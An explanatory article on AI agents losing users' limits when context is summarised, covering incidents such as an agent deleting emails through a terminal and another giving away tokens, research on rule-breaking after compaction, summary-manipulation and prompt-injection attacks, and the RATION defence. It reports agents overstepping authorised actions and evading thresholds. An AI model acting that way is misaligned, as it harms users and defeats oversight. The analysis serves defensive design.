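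A rule that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have saved the emails, provided it covered every route to the inbox. The agent used terminal commands, so a check on a dedicated "delete email" tool would not have stopped it. Read-only access enforced by the mail service would have blocked deletions from the terminal too.

### Lobstar Wilde's tip

The third agent never had a limit. In February 2026, Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency. HODL FM quotes him as announcing, "Told him make no mistakes." In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash writes that he also told the agent to be itself and have fun. Neither instruction limited how much the agent could send to a stranger.

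The agent had been regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of a token that strangers had named after it and sending the tokens to people who begged for money online. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth but sent all 52 million tokens in the wallet. Pash values them at about $450,000, while Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives the agent's own figure of about $250,000. Any valuation is rough because the token was days old.

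Pash traces the mistake to a crash that ended the agent's session when the name of a tool call exceeded 200 characters. He had to start a new session, and although the agent's files survived, the earlier conversation was no longer in the model's context. The agent used old logs to reconstruct its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not recover the fact that the token's creator had already given it 5% of the supply. After the purchase, it checked its balance and assumed it had just bought the whole amount. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before compaction, but the crash bypassed that step.

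A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the tokens from being given away. The program would have needed only a rough price for the token, because the transfer was about 800 to 1,500 times the intended amount. The deposit did not limit the loss, because the tokens had arrived as a gift. Pash ended the day with more than $300,000 in the wallet, so he lost a windfall but none of his original $50,000.

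### How often summaries lose limits

These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because people publicise disasters and nobody counts the sessions in which an agent waited for permission. Experiments give a better idea of the frequency, at least for compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that when a model writes the summary, it keeps what it needs to continue the task. The model can continue without a user's limit, but it needs the limit to do the task correctly. The summary still reads well without the limit, so nothing alerts the user that it is missing. In one session that Wang and colleagues ran, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

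Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary of the conversation dropped 19% of them by one model's judgment and 24.5% by another's. It dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The 36.8% figure is probably the best available guide to how often summaries would drop spending and loss limits, although it comes from programming.

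Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with only 17% of constraints surviving on average. Their main tests were harsher, with a constraint placed at the start of roughly 75,000 words of other material, and most of their summarising models were fairly small. The strongest model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% of constraints in one setting and 6.7% in another.

Agents also tend to lose more limits as a conversation is repeatedly summarized. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. An agent that manages someone's money for months would go through many summaries, and once a limit has disappeared, later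 summaries have no source to restore it from.

When a rule is missing, agents often break it, but not always. *Governance Decay* (2026) compared agents before and after compaction in 1,323 runs. They never broke the rules while the full policy was in view, but broke them in 30% of runs after compaction, and in 59% with some models. The paper also describes an attack in which an outsider influences the summary so that it leaves out a legitimate rule.

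Shortening a conversation can remove the user's constraints, depending on what the program cuts, although *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that only rewriting causes this loss. Replacing old tool results with placeholders leaves the user's messages intact. But when Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting anything, the constraints at the start disappeared entirely.

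To fix this, they had a small model read each user message, copy any constraints to a separate list, and add the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, the list is still only text, and a model may disregard it, as some agents disregarded the repeated instruction in the email experiment.

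### Taking limits out of the request before work starts

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) moves the limits outside the model. The system, developed at the AI company Perplexity with two universities, mainly defends against hidden instructions in the web pages and files an agent reads. Before a task begins, an LLM extracts explicit constraints from the user's request. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against them, so compaction can't remove a limit once the program has it.

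An explicit constraint restricts a value ("send only to this address"), a single action ("at most $200 per transfer") or a total ("at most three emails").

RATION adds implicit limits based on the type of task. It sorts past requests into categories, such as payments or trading, and examines how agents carried them out when nobody was attacking. For each category, it permits only the tools that appear in those records. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of past runs stayed within.

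The program blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the permitted list. When a call would exceed a threshold, however, the program only pauses it, prompts the model to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. After six pauses, the threshold is more than 11 times its original level. A persistent agent can therefore get past the threshold, so it is unsuitable as a loss limit.

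Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks. Each cell shows the result without RATION, then with it.

| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
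| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The changes in the last column are within the margin of error, so RATION improved safety with little or no harm to ordinary work. A cruder defence, which fixes a short list of tools in advance, stopped more attacks on DTap, but the agent completed only 29% of ordinary tasks under it. In DTap's finance tasks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 32.8% to 10.3%.

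Most of the protection came from the user's own words. On AgentDyn, explicit constraints alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the implicit limits accounted for the rest of the reduction. The size of the benefit depends on the model. The last three tests used GPT-4.1. Without any defence, the newer GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all the AgentDyn and AgentDojo attacks, but 43.2% of those in ASB still succeeded.

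Another experiment is closer to the three incidents because it had no attacker. When a web page was missing, undefended agents often went looking in places the user hadn't authorised, and 83.3% of runs became unsafe, compared with none with RATION. That result comes from only 12 tasks.

### Would RATION have stopped the three incidents?

RATION could express Yue's instruction as a limit of zero deletions, but her agent deleted emails through a general terminal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the program has little to check in such a tool, because it accepts any command as free text. Banning terminal commands would also have stopped the agent from reading the inbox. With a separate tool for deletions, the limit would have worked.

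The Replit freeze raises the same difficulty if the agent could send free-form commands to the database. The freeze also had to last beyond a single request. RATION writes a new policy for each task, so a freeze declared on Monday would not automatically apply to a task requested on Tuesday. A designer could combine the two systems by collecting limits from every user message, as Wang and colleagues do, and having a program enforce each limit until the user withdraws it.

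RATION would probably have let Lobstar Wilde's transfer through. Pash had not stated an amount for it to extract, and its implicit limits count calls, not money. Sending 52 million tokens takes one call, the same as sending a few thousand. Du and colleagues suggest adding measures for particular fields. For payments, the obvious one is the value of each transfer.

### When the extraction is wrong

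If the LLM returns a constraint that the program can't use, such as one that names a nonexistent tool, RATION asks the LLM once more. If the answer is still invalid, the task goes ahead with the implicit limits but no explicit constraints. If the LLM fails twice to choose a valid category, RATION doesn't try to extract explicit constraints. Either way, a user who wrote "at most $200" has no such limit. For payments, it would be safer to stop and ask the user.

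A valid but mistaken constraint, such as $200 per transfer when the user meant $200 in total, is harder to detect. The main tests count successful attacks and completed tasks, so they would reveal a misread limit only if it changed either count. Du and colleagues manually checked the choice of category for 100 tasks and found no mistakes, but choosing a category is easier than interpreting a limit.

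A vague preference such as "keep it low risk" would probably produce no limits in RATION, which instructs the LLM not to add restrictions the user didn't state and to return an empty list if none apply to the tools. An empty list is better than an invented number, but the user needs to know that the list is empty. Du and colleagues propose asking the user when a call violates the policy, but that can't help with a missing limit, because no call will violate it. Showing the user the extracted list before the agent starts would reveal that the limit is missing.

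### When the category doesn't fit

If a request matches no category, RATION permits every available tool and applies the highest threshold found in any category. Unusual requests therefore get the loosest implicit limits. That keeps the agent useful, but a cautious user would arguably want the tightest limits on an unfamiliar financial task.

The categories also group tasks without accounting for differences between users. Suppose 95% of past trading tasks involved no more than 12 orders. A user who expects two trades gets the same threshold of 12 as someone who trades all day, and the threshold doesn't limit the size of each order. A threshold based on the user's own history would fit better, but a new user has no history.

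Unrepresentative records can also make the limits too strict. When Du and colleagues built the implicit limits from invented requests instead of the original ones, agents completed about 48% of ordinary ASB tasks, down from 80%. Successful attacks stayed at zero, so a developer who monitored only safety would not have noticed the drop in completed tasks.
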